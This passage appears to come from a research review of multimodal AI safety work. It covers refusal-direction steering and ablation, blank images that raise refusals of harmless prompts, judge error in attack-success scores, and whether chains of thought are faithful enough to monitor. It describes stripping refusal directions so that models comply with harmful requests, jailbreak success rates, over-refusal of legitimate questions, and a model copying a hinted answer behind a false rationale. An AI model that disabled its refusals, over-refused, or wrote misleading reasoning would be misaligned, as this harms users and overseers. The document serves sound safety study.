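The same study includes a comparison similar to a placebo control. Multiplying all activations in layers 18–22 by 1.15, without a safety direction, raised refusals of harmful images from 72% to 96% and refusals of benign inputs from 26% to 91%. The strongest early-layer steering produced about as many refusals, so a rise in refusals alone is poor evidence that a direction represents safety.

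The study's check for lost ability is also limited. Accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a text-only knowledge test, stayed at 44% after scaling. But if those questions came without an image, changes to the vision encoder couldn't have affected the answers.

### Where audio models use refusal information

Reading a safety signal from a layer and changing the model's behaviour at that layer can give different results in audio models too. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used a synthetic voice to read out 588 harmful prompts and 588 harmless prompts on the same subjects. They measured the model's leaning towards refusal from its first output token:

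$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \text{refusal}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{compliance}} e^{z_t}.$$

The first sum covers openings such as "Sorry", the second covers openings such as "Sure", and $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The researchers intervened at one site at a time, removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and then restoring the activation's original length. They fitted the directions on some categories of harm and tested them on four others.

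In Qwen2.5-Omni, $G$ for harmful prompts averaged 6.85 before any change. Removing the direction had these effects:

| Site | Change in $G$ |
|---|---|
| Projector between audio encoder and decoder | −0.013 |
| Decoder layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Decoder layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Decoder layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Decoder layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Decoder layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 8, harmful and harmless prompts were almost perfectly separable (AUROC of at least 0.997), but removing the direction there had very little effect. At layer 16, restoring each prompt's own value along the direction recovered 95% of the lost margin on average, while restoring a random coordinate recovered none of it.

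Layer 8 may still matter. Removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered $G$ by 6.01, so later layers may compensate when only one layer changes. But layer 15 also has a large effect of its own, so the role of the earlier layers is unclear. The tested projector directions hardly mattered, but silencing the whole audio encoder lowered $G$ by 4.7, so the model does use the audio.

Part of the effect at layer 16 came from the form of the prompts. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the harmless ones followed templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts, the change in $G$ shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. They also built eight directions from harmless prompts alone. These changed $G$ by 0.47 on average, ignoring sign, but one of them changed it by 1.89, slightly more than the refitted direction did. Foo and Lee therefore call the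 direction "refusal-linked" and don't claim it represents harmfulness.

Removing random directions changed $G$ by at most 0.02, but this is a weak comparison because each removal takes away almost none of the activation, as in the Chameleon experiments. The directions built from harmless prompts are a more demanding control.

The text direction carried over to speech in this model. On speech, removing a direction fitted on written prompts had 99% of the effect of removing one fitted on audio. On text, removing the audio direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text one. The recordings were word-for-word readings of the written prompts, so the model may have converted the speech into something close to text before using it. On 47 paraphrased recordings, 75% of the effect remained, so shared wording can't explain all of it. The tests did not include recordings of real speakers.

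A change in $G$ doesn't guarantee a change in the answer. Removing the direction lowered $G$ by 5.6 to 7.7 in Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral, Ultravox and DeSTA, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75%, 49%, 10% and 0% respectively. Ultravox started with a margin of 13.12, so it would still lean towards refusal after a fall of 7.69. This comparison is approximate because the starting margins come from separate runs. A defence that raises $G$ likewise needs testing on complete answers.

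### Adding a safety direction to Qwen3-VL-8B

In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the way a model uses images can affect whether a steering direction works. They compared two modes of Qwen3-VL-8B. In direct mode, the model responds to a harmful request immediately. In tool mode, it first solves a harmless visual puzzle with an image tool and then receives the request. They fitted a separate direction for each mode by subtracting the average activation for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones.

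In direct mode, adding the direct-mode direction lowered the attack success rate from 36.6% to 23.8%, while adding the tool-mode direction lowered it only to 34.5%. Transfer between modes was uneven, because the direct-mode direction also helped in tool mode, where it lowered attack success from 19.8% to 11.9%. As steering strength increased in tool mode, attack success fell and then rose again.

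The fall in the attack success rate to 23.8% is promising but imprecise. The percentages are consistent with 37 and 24 successful attacks on 101 test requests, half of the study's 202. If the two runs are treated as independent, the fall is 12.9 points ± 12.5. Comparing the answers request by request would probably narrow this interval.

Variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Five identical unsteered runs in tool mode gave attack success rates from 17.3% to 24.8%. Tian and colleagues therefore compared each intervention with an unsteered run in the same batch. This reduces the problem, but the 7.9-point fall in tool mode is still about as large as the spread between identical runs.

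It is also unclear which direction lowered attack success in direct mode. In the main results, the team attributes the drop to the direct-mode direction, but the appendix describes a test that held that direction at a fixed strength and varied the tool-mode direction. The team also reports neither a random-direction control nor a benign refusal rate, so attack success could have fallen because steering made the model refuse nearly any request or garbled its answers.

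### Why one vector fails on some inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on particular inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied why this happens in a text-only model, Llama 2-7B-Chat. He used 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset he built a vector from 250 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer, then tested it on 500 other prompts.

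The steering vectors worked better when the differences between paired prompts pointed the same way. Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.32, so the average vector leaves out most of the change that each input needs.

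Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along the vector. If the means are 2 apart, $d'$ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2.

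Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model, but both measures take little compute to calculate before steering.

An unstable vector is a less likely explanation. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs, although the two samples overlap, which inflates the similarity somewhat. A vector can therefore be repeatable and still fail on many inputs. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting directions were clearly different but worked about equally well, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as the model's true representation of a behaviour.

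POPE is an extreme case of disagreement between inputs. Parekh and colleagues built each vector by subtracting the incorrect answer from the correct one, so it points from "no" to "yes" for half the questions and from "yes" to "no" for the other half. Averaging the vectors should therefore cancel much of this difference. On the random questions, the average vector lowered accuracy slightly, from 84.1% to 83.5%, while the predicted vectors raised it to 87.7%.

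To predict the right vector, though, the network has to detect whether the object is present. It acts as a classifier trained on 70% of the questions and their correct answers, and its output goes back into the model. A demanding test would use only photographs that were not in its training data.

### Matching before comparing

Researchers can almost always get more refusals by steering harder, so the method with the highest refusal rate isn't necessarily the most precise. A fair comparison holds something equal across methods, and what to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison.

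To test whether the content of a steering direction matters, experimenters match a control by strength, by adding a random vector of the same length or, for removals, removing the same amount of activation. To test which defence is better, they match by side effect. They run each method at several strengths and compare attack success at settings where the methods refuse benign requests equally often or reduce quality equally. These settings should be chosen on different data from those used for the final scores.

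D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, a trained detector that replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. On InternVL3.5, MARS refused 70.4% of harmful pictures and SASA refused 60.2%, which they count in favour of MARS. But MARS also refused 10.3% of harmless pictures, compared with 4.9% for SASA. A more sensitive SASA might match MARS on both rates, so these figures don't show which is better. On Molmo2, MARS did better on both rates, refusing more harmful pictures (68.1% against 64.2%) and fewer harmless ones (7.3% against 15.2%).

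Parekh and colleagues used both kinds of matching for safety steering on LLaVA-1.5. They scaled a random direction to the length of their own vectors, and they chose each method's best strength among those that reduced answer quality by less than 10%. The unsafe score is the share of answers a judge model rates unsafe, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds.

| Method | Unsafe score | Refers user to an expert (%) | Quality (0–9) |
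|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.276 | 25.0 | 6.92 |
| Random direction | 0.183 | 22.4 | 6.36 |
| Average vector, all behaviours | 0.161 | 32.9 | 6.61 |
| Average vector, refusal only | 0.089 | 27.6 | 6.42 |
| Predicted vector | 0.082 | 39.5 | 6.56 |

The random direction lowered the unsafe score by a third. Without that control, readers would have wrongly attributed most of the improvement from the average vector for all behaviours to its content. The predicted vector lowered the unsafe score more than the random one and reduced quality less, so its content matters.

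The predicted vector's advantage over the refusal-only average vector is much less certain. The difference of 0.007 in unsafe score corresponds to about two of the roughly 306 test requests. The predicted vector did better at referring users to experts, which was scored only on legal, financial and medical questions. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 referrals out of 76, compared with 25 for the average vector built from all behaviours. These results modestly support adapting the vector to the input.

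Both directions stayed within the 10% limit on quality loss, but quality fell by 8% with the random direction and 5% with the predicted one, so the side effects weren't equal. The limit also doesn't cover refusals of harmless requests, which need to be measured on a separate set of such requests.

### Side effects of steering for other aims

Steering a model for a trait unrelated to refusal can still change its safety. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six text-only models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave the models 100 harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Without a template, the changes were usually below 15 points.

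The overlap between a trait's vector and the model's refusal direction predicted these changes well in most models. Under one jailbreak template, the cosine between the two explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. In the largest, Qwen 32B, the fitted slope implies that a vector with a cosine 0.1 lower would raise attack success by about 29 points more at the highest strength. Each model's fit used only about nine vectors, so the high percentages are based on few data points.

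Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests. A self-awareness vector that opposed the refusal direction reduced these refusals, while a vector aligned with the refusal direction raised them sharply. A developer who checked only these refusals would have seen the self-awareness vector as an improvement.

If the overlap causes the damage, a developer should be able to reduce the damage by removing the overlap and keeping the rest of the vector. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction. The average size of the change in attack success fell in every model, by 11% to 25%. This supports the view that the damage is partly separable from the intended effect, but at least three quarters of the change remained. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers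 may rebuild the component they removed. The cosine may also predict the change in attack success so well because it correlates with other differences between vectors. For example, a vector for a trait that makes a model more compliant could oppose the refusal direction and also weaken refusals in ways that this direction doesn't capture.

Using lower strengths, or steering only selected inputs as MARS does, could further reduce the side effects. Any correction also has to preserve the trait the developer wanted. In Qwen 14B, removing the overlap reduced the average change under one jailbreak template from 20.6 to 17.4 points, so developers would still need to rerun the safety tests on the corrected vector.

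## Does a safety score survive a change of image, interface or judge?

When developers rerun a safety test after changing a model, they can compare the new score with the old one only if the test stayed the same. Changing whether each request comes with an image, or who or what labels the answers, can change a score as much as many interventions do.

### A blank image and more refusals

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent text requests to four models that run on their providers' servers. They sent each request once as plain text and once with a blank white image attached. The image file was always the same, so it carried no information about any particular request.

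All the prompts in the main test were harmless. Neutral prompts were ordinary instructions. Borderline prompts, from a benchmark called OR-Bench, sound harmful but aren't. Topic-matched prompts cover the same subjects as a set of harmful requests. Each cell gives the refusal rate without the image, then with it, for 100 prompts:

| Model | Neutral (%) | Borderline (%) | Topic-matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
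| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

Three of the four models refused far more borderline prompts with the image included. Refusal rates for neutral prompts hardly changed except in Flash-Lite, so the image mainly affects requests already close to being refused. The extra refusals affect people with legitimate questions about subjects such as privacy, self-harm or violence. None of the four was its maker's newest model, and current ones may behave differently.

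### Ruling out other explanations

A blank white picture could be a special case, for instance because it resembles a failed upload, so the team repeated the borderline test with a line drawing of a rabbit. The same three models refused 58%, 44% and 63% of the prompts, so the effect doesn't require a blank image. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 25% with the drawing and 15% without it, but when the team repeated this comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

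The choice of image changes the size of the effect. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. A picture of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape raised refusals by 30 points in Flash-Lite and 28 points in Claude, compared with a blank image of the same size. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied by no more than 8 points across images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model run on the team's own server, colour made little difference, but enlarging a blank image from 256 to 1,536 pixels a side raised refusals by 16 points.

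A larger image adds more tokens to the input, so the length of the input might explain the effect. To test this, Zhang and colleagues repeated a neutral filler sentence until the text had grown by about as many tokens as an image would add. These are the refusal rates for Qwen3-VL-8B on borderline prompts:

| Tokens added | As filler text (%) | As a blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 |
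| About 64 | 47 | 73 |
| About 260 | 50 | 76 |
| About 2,310 | 54 | 86 |

Filler text never raised refusals above the starting rate, so length alone can't explain the effect in this model.

Another possibility is that models react to the idea of an image rather than the image itself. The team tested this with a system message (an instruction the operator places before the conversation) that mentioned an image but was true whether or not there was one. Adding the message changed Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate from 51% to 59% without the image, and from 81% to 79% with it. When the message was present in both conditions, adding the image turned 20 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers. The message may still have a small effect of its own, because the test could only detect effects of about 10 points or more.

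The blank image alone had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but adding a system message that told the model to disregard the image raised refusals from 15% to 47%. With no image attached, Flash refused 14% of prompts without a system message and 24% when the message was "Respond to the text of the request." When the message also described any attached file as a placeholder, the rate was 40%, and replacing "file" with "image" left it at 39%. Mentioning an attachment was therefore enough to raise the model's refusal rate. In the other three hosted models, the instruction to disregard the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase caused by the blank image.

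Providers may also add filters or process images differently. The team ran the same copy of Gemma 3 12B on a commercial host and on its own server. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points in any condition, and the blank image raised refusals by 7 points on both. We can't infer from such a small increase how much Claude's provider contributes to the 51-point rise in Claude's refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B is more informative because its refusals rose by about 30 points on a server with no filter.

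### Counting the answers that change

The comparison at 2,310 tokens shows how to test such differences. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54 of 100 prompts with filler text and 86 of the same 100 with the image. It refused 33 prompts only with the image and one only with the filler. The other 66 had the same outcome in both conditions, so they don't favour either.

If the image and the filler had the same effect, each of the 34 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Of the $2^{34}$ possible sequences, one has no changes in the rarer direction and 34 have exactly one. Doubling the total allows for an equally uneven split the other way:

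$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 34}{2^{34}} = \frac{2 \times 35}{2^{34}} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation. The effect size, which the p-value doesn't measure, is 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about ±10 if we calculate it from the differences on each prompt.

The test assumes that the two conditions differ only in what the researchers changed. The autism study found that hosted models can answer identical requests differently. Providers can also update their systems between experiments. Even on the team's own server, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate without an image was 51%, 54% and 53% in three separate jobs. If researchers collect the answers without an image one month and the answers with an image the next, they count any such difference as an effect of the image.

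Zhang and colleagues therefore collected both conditions at the same time in a single job. They still sent each condition as its own batch, so as a further check they shuffled all 200 requests together. With the requests shuffled, refusals rose by 42 points in Claude and 18 in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 38 and 22 in the matching batched runs. Flash-Lite repeated its earlier answers word for word, so its increase was identical and can't show whether batching matters.

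### A sampling mistake and models without the effect

The team found that its first measurement had mistakenly covered only two of the benchmark's ten categories, deception and harassment, because it used the first 100 borderline prompts from a file sorted by category. It then retested the three affected hosted models with 30 prompts from each category.

Refusals rose by 52.3 points in Claude, 36.3 in GPT-4o mini and 34.7 in Flash-Lite. They rose in every category for every model, and 26 of these 30 increases were significant after correcting for multiple tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first sample understated the increase, but only Flash-Lite's figure, previously 23, changed by more than a few points. The increases also varied widely between categories. Claude's refusals rose by 80 points on prompts about deception and by 20 on prompts about unethical conduct.

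Most of the five open models tested didn't show the effect. Refusals of borderline prompts rose from 51% to 83% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but stayed at 37% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and went from 4% to 3% in Pixtral-12B. They rose by 7 points in InternVL3-8B and 9 points in Gemma 3 12B, but neither increase was significant after correction. The team chose Qwen3-VL-8B for its follow-up experiments because that model showed a large effect, which could have been luck. But two new runs gave increases of 28 and 29 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

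On harmful requests, the blank image raised attack success from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, both open models. Each model therefore needs testing even to establish whether the image makes it more or less safe.

An average over models can hide such differences. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) evaluated 16 models and found that blank, noise and nature images raised average attack success by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Irrelevant images may have little effect on those models, or increases in some models may cancel decreases in others. Images related to the request raised the average by 8 to 13 points, so an image's content can matter as well as its presence.

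### Is the extra caution a mistake?

The extra refusals could be reasonable if people attach images more often to risky requests, since an attachment would then be a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues can't rule this out because they have no data on real users. They reply that a reasonable rule would treat all uninformative images alike, whereas the models respond differently depending on colour and size.

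This reply is persuasive for black and white images but less so for the picture of a typed sentence. Harmful instructions can arrive as text inside an image, so a model might sensibly be more careful with any picture that contains writing.

The extra caution also has a benefit. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success from 18% to 0% in Claude, from 11% to 5% in Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% in GPT-4o mini, though the last change wasn't significant. Whether this justifies the cost depends on the share of requests that are harmful, $\pi$, and on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. The two balance when one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ needless refusals, where

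$$k = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{rise in benign refusals}}{\text{fall in attack success}}.$$

If 1% of requests are harmful, Claude's figures give $k = 99 \times 51/18 \approx 280$. This is too high for ordinary use, because it treats every harmless request as borderline. If only one in twenty harmless requests were borderline and the image had no effect on the others, $k$ would be about 14.

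### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

All these rates depend on a judge's labels. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers. Suppose the judge correctly flags a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. The reported rate $q$ and the corrected rate are then

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

For example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, so it reports 90 + 45 = 135 harmful answers. The reported attack success rate is 13.5%, and the correction recovers the true one:

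$$\frac{0.135 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.10.$$

Now suppose a defence lowers the true rate to 4%. The judge flags 36 of the 40 harmful answers and 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 8.4%. The defence has removed 60% of the harmful answers, but the reported rate has fallen by only 38%.

Errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$ carry over into the corrected rate. If a team checks the judge on 100 harmless answers and finds five mistakes, the 95% interval for $f$ is roughly 2% to 11%. At a reported rate of 13.5%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The same formula works for benign refusals if $s$ is the share of real refusals that the judge detects and $f$ is the share of other answers that it mislabels as refusals.

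A judge who is equally strict in both conditions shrinks the difference between them by the factor $s - f$, which is 0.85 in the example, though Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference stays intact. The problem is more serious if the judge's error rates differ between conditions. For example, an image might make answers more hesitant, and the judge might mistake some of these answers for refusals. If adding an image raises $f$ from 5% to 9%, the reported refusal rate rises from 13.5% to 17.1% even though the true rate is the same.

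The team checked its main judge, GPT-5 mini, against 100 answers that a person had labelled in an earlier study. The judge overstated refusals by 4.1 points for text requests and 7.8 points for requests with images. The extra error with images was about 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.3 to 15.9. Judge error therefore can't explain Claude's large increases, but it could account for much of Flash-Lite's original 23-point increase. The images in the earlier study weren't blank, so the error might differ with blank ones.

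### Agreement depends on what the judge decides

Judges usually agree about refusals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro relabelled 2,200 of the answers, its labels matched GPT-5 mini's in 94.4% of cases. Of these, 1,800 were replies to harmless requests, where the judge only had to decide whether the model had refused. The effect of the blank image was also similar under both judges, with increases of 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points using Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels.

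Deciding whether an answer is harmful is more difficult. On a set of human-labeled answers, GPT-5 mini flagged 50% as harmful and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 33%. Switching from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore lower the measured attack success rate by about a third for the same answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that attack success rates for the same stored answers differed by a factor of two to four between judges, mainly because the judges disagreed about partly completed code. Attack success rates from studies with different judges aren't comparable unless someone relabels the answers with a common judge.

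A high rate of agreement can also be misleading when few answers are harmful. Suppose two judges each flag three of 100 answers and have only one of those in common. They agree on 96 answers, but mostly because both leave almost everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $A$ with the agreement $C$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C} = \frac{0.96 - 0.942}{1 - 0.942} \approx 0.31.$$

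Agreement between GPT-5 mini and the human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for refusals and 0.68 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

In MMJailBench, the judge was also one of the 16 models under test, which is another reason to use more than one judge. GPT-5 rated every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and ratings of 4 or 5 counted as successful attacks. GPT-5 also had the lowest attack success rate, 2.2%, compared with 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may well be the safest of the 16, but relabelling the answers with another company's model would test whether GPT-5 rates its own answers as less harmful than they are.

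*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for text-only models, describes reliance on a single judge as inconsistent and biased. It reports results from two judges, LLaMA Guard and GPT-4o mini, so readers can see how far the scores depend on the judge. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so some human labels remain necessary.

### What a judge needs to see

A judge of multimodal behaviour may need the image, the text or both. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VLMs that check whether a robot's task is dangerous. These judges label a planned action instead of a written answer, but the same two error rates apply.

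| Judge | Input | Hazards flagged, $s$ (%) | Safe tasks flagged, $f$ (%) | $s - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7 | 15.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100.0 | 30.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text only | 91.6 | 25.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image only | 24.2 | 12.6 | 11.6 |

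Given only the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged every task, so it caught every hazard but was useless as a judge. Adding the image to the text cut false alarms by about half or slightly less, but the judges also missed more hazards. The last column, which is the divisor in the correction formula, barely changed. The image mostly made the judges less likely to flag any task, and only slightly better at telling safe tasks from dangerous ones.

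The text was so informative because the safe and dangerous versions of a task have different instructions, such as putting a power bank on a tray (safe) or on a cooktop (dangerous). A text-only judge would do no better than chance when only the picture differs, as in the earlier question about crossing at a traffic light.

Error rates also varied by type of hazard. With both inputs, Qwen3-VL-32B flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. A correction based on one overall error rate would therefore be wrong for a test with a different mix of hazards.

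### Should safety evaluation measure control?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that correct safety labels reveal too little about a model. They want evaluations to report four further properties of the internal signal associated with a safety judgement:

- Detectability: a probe can read the signal from the activations.
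- Cross-modal specificity: the signal depends on the combination of image and text.
- Intervention sensitivity: changing the signal changes a stated target.
- Selectivity: the same change leaves harmless inputs alone.

They tested the proposal on material that is toxic only by implication, using LlavaGuard, a VLM built as a safety filter, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B. Their probes classified inputs as harmless, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic. The Qwen3.5 probe was 88.2% accurate on groups of examples it hadn't seen in training. But it didn't depend on the image for this accuracy, since the average probability it gave the correct class on implicitly toxic examples was 0.812 with image and text and 0.824 with text alone.

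The ordinary LlavaGuard probe was 91.3% accurate on a random split but only 33.4% on new groups, about what guessing among three classes would give. To isolate what the combination contributes, Park and colleagues subtracted the activations for each input alone:

$$r = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}} + \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ is the average activation for harmless pairs. A probe trained on $r$ was 98.4% accurate on new groups, and its average probability of implicit toxicity fell from 0.862 to 0.017 when they removed the image. These results are a good argument for reporting specificity alongside accuracy, although removing the image also gives the probe an unusual input, which could cause part of the fall.

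The evidence for control is weaker. The team trained an SAE on each model's activations and a classifier on the SAE's features, then set the most relevant features to zero. In LlavaGuard, zeroing four or eight features removed the signal of implicit toxicity and left the classification of harmless inputs almost unchanged. Zeroing one or 16 features made the classifier label all harmless inputs as explicitly toxic. No setting worked for Qwen3.5. In both models, the classifier reads these features directly, so zeroing them can change its output even if the VLM doesn't use them.

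The effect on LlavaGuard's actual answers was small and depended on the judge. On 200 examples that called for a refusal, the share of answers judged unsafe fell from 95.5% to 92.0% with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both judges received instructions that described the input as unsafe and counted anything short of a clear refusal as a violation, so these scores measure missing refusals more than harmful content.

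A fall of 3.5 points is a net change of seven answers. Its statistical significance depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Park and colleagues don't report. If seven became safe and none became unsafe, the McNemar test gives $p = 0.016$. If 12 became safe and five became unsafe, the fall is the same but $p = 0.14$.

The controls don't show that the chosen features were special either. The random control was weak for the same reason as in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. It zeroed one or two of the SAE's 16,384 features, of which only 128 are active on any input. Removing the difference between the average activations for implicitly toxic and harmless inputs worked as well as the best SAE feature, so the SAE wasn't necessary for the result.

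Park and colleagues' measures, especially the requirement to report how the same edit affects harmless inputs, are appropriate for studies that claim to control a model through its internals. But it is too early to require them in every safety evaluation. The team acknowledges that its failure to control Qwen3.5 may come from the features and edits it tried, and outside testers usually can't access the activations of commercial models. A model can also behave safely without any single feature that researchers can adjust, so a poor controllability result wouldn't show that it is unsafe.

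## Can a model's written reasoning be used to check how it reached an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Using this text to check how a model reached its answer doesn't require access to activations, but it assumes that the text describes what the model did. Under that assumption, "angle 1 in the diagram is 50°, so angle 2 is 130°" suggests that the model looked at the diagram, and "the note says the answer is C" suggests that it relied on the note. If the model names an option without giving any steps, it may have guessed. However, a model can write a fluent account of a diagram that it hardly used.

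### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict a property of interest. For example, if a model solves geometry problems from photographed worksheets and some prompts include a suggested answer, an observer might use the reasoning to predict whether the model copied that answer.

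- Faithful but not monitorable: the model misreads a 60° angle as 50°, writes "angle 1 is 50°" and calculates its answer from that number. The text accurately records the process, but an observer who wants to catch misreadings and sees only the text can't tell that the number is wrong.
- Monitorable but not faithful: the model copies the suggested answer and writes "this is clear from the diagram". It writes this sentence whenever it copies and shows a calculation whenever it doesn't. The sentence is false, but an observer who has noticed the pattern can predict the copying every time.

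Monitorability depends on the observer and on the property. Someone who could also see the worksheet would catch the misreading.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. They also distinguish visibility (whether an observer can see the reasoning at all) and localizability (whether researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour). They support the argument with two case studies of text-only models.

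In the first, DeepSeek-14B judged whether pieces of code contained security flaws. Removing a direction linked to identifying a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11 ($p = 0.051$). The researchers take this as evidence relevant to faithfulness. However, a jury of three GPT models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, graded 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by labelling every analysis "correct". In one case the jury accepted a claim that null characters embedded in a string caused a buffer overflow, although the functions all stop at the same null character.

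In the second study, the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a Stanford professor. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly sorted all 22 selected cases into those where the model had switched to the professor's answer and those where it hadn't. But seven patching analyses found no compact site in the model that controlled the switch.

The conclusion is sound, but it follows more from the definitions than from these cases. The first study's evidence of faithfulness is slight, because only 36 of the 59 cases gave readable verdicts both with and without the removal. Its test set also deliberately overrepresents cases that an earlier monitor got wrong, so the jury's accuracy would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. In the second study, the failure to find a compact mechanism doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor could also have succeeded without the reasoning,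 because it had the correct answers, and a rule that looked only at the model's final answer also sorted all 22 cases correctly.

Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning should list each link the claim depends on, from the model's computation to the text and from the text to the monitor's verdict, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A developer who says its model is monitorable should name the monitor, the property being monitored and the baseline. The developer should also say whether the monitor read the raw reasoning or the summary that customers see, because a summary can leave out hesitation and self-correction.

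### Is the answer settled before the reasoning?

If a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning, the written reasoning can't have produced the answer, though it may still correctly describe why the model chose it. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in 18 vision-language models, some with ordinary instruction training and others with extra training to reason at length.

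The researchers cut off each chain of thought after every step, added "Answer:" and measured the probability the model gave each option. When the final answer was right, the probability of the correct option rose along the chain. When it was wrong, the probability of the correct option fell, while that of the option the model finally chose stayed high or rose. The researchers had grouped the examples by whether the final answer was right, so the groups had to differ by the end, but the difference appeared within the first few steps. They conclude that later reasoning mostly reinforces an early choice.

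In one example, two lines cross and angle 1 is 50°. The diagram shows angle 2 opposite angle 1, so angle 2 is also 50°. Two models treated the angles as adjacent and answered 130°. The reasoning-trained model gave a longer explanation but repeated the mistake without checking it.

The team also measured how often reasoning corrects a first answer:

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected}}{\text{answers wrong at first}} - \frac{\text{right answers overturned}}{\text{answers right at first}}.$$

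The table applies this formula to the published counts for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 problems from MathVerse, a set of math questions with diagrams. In the image-only version of the problems, the question is part of the picture.

| Version | Problem format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Full text and diagram | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
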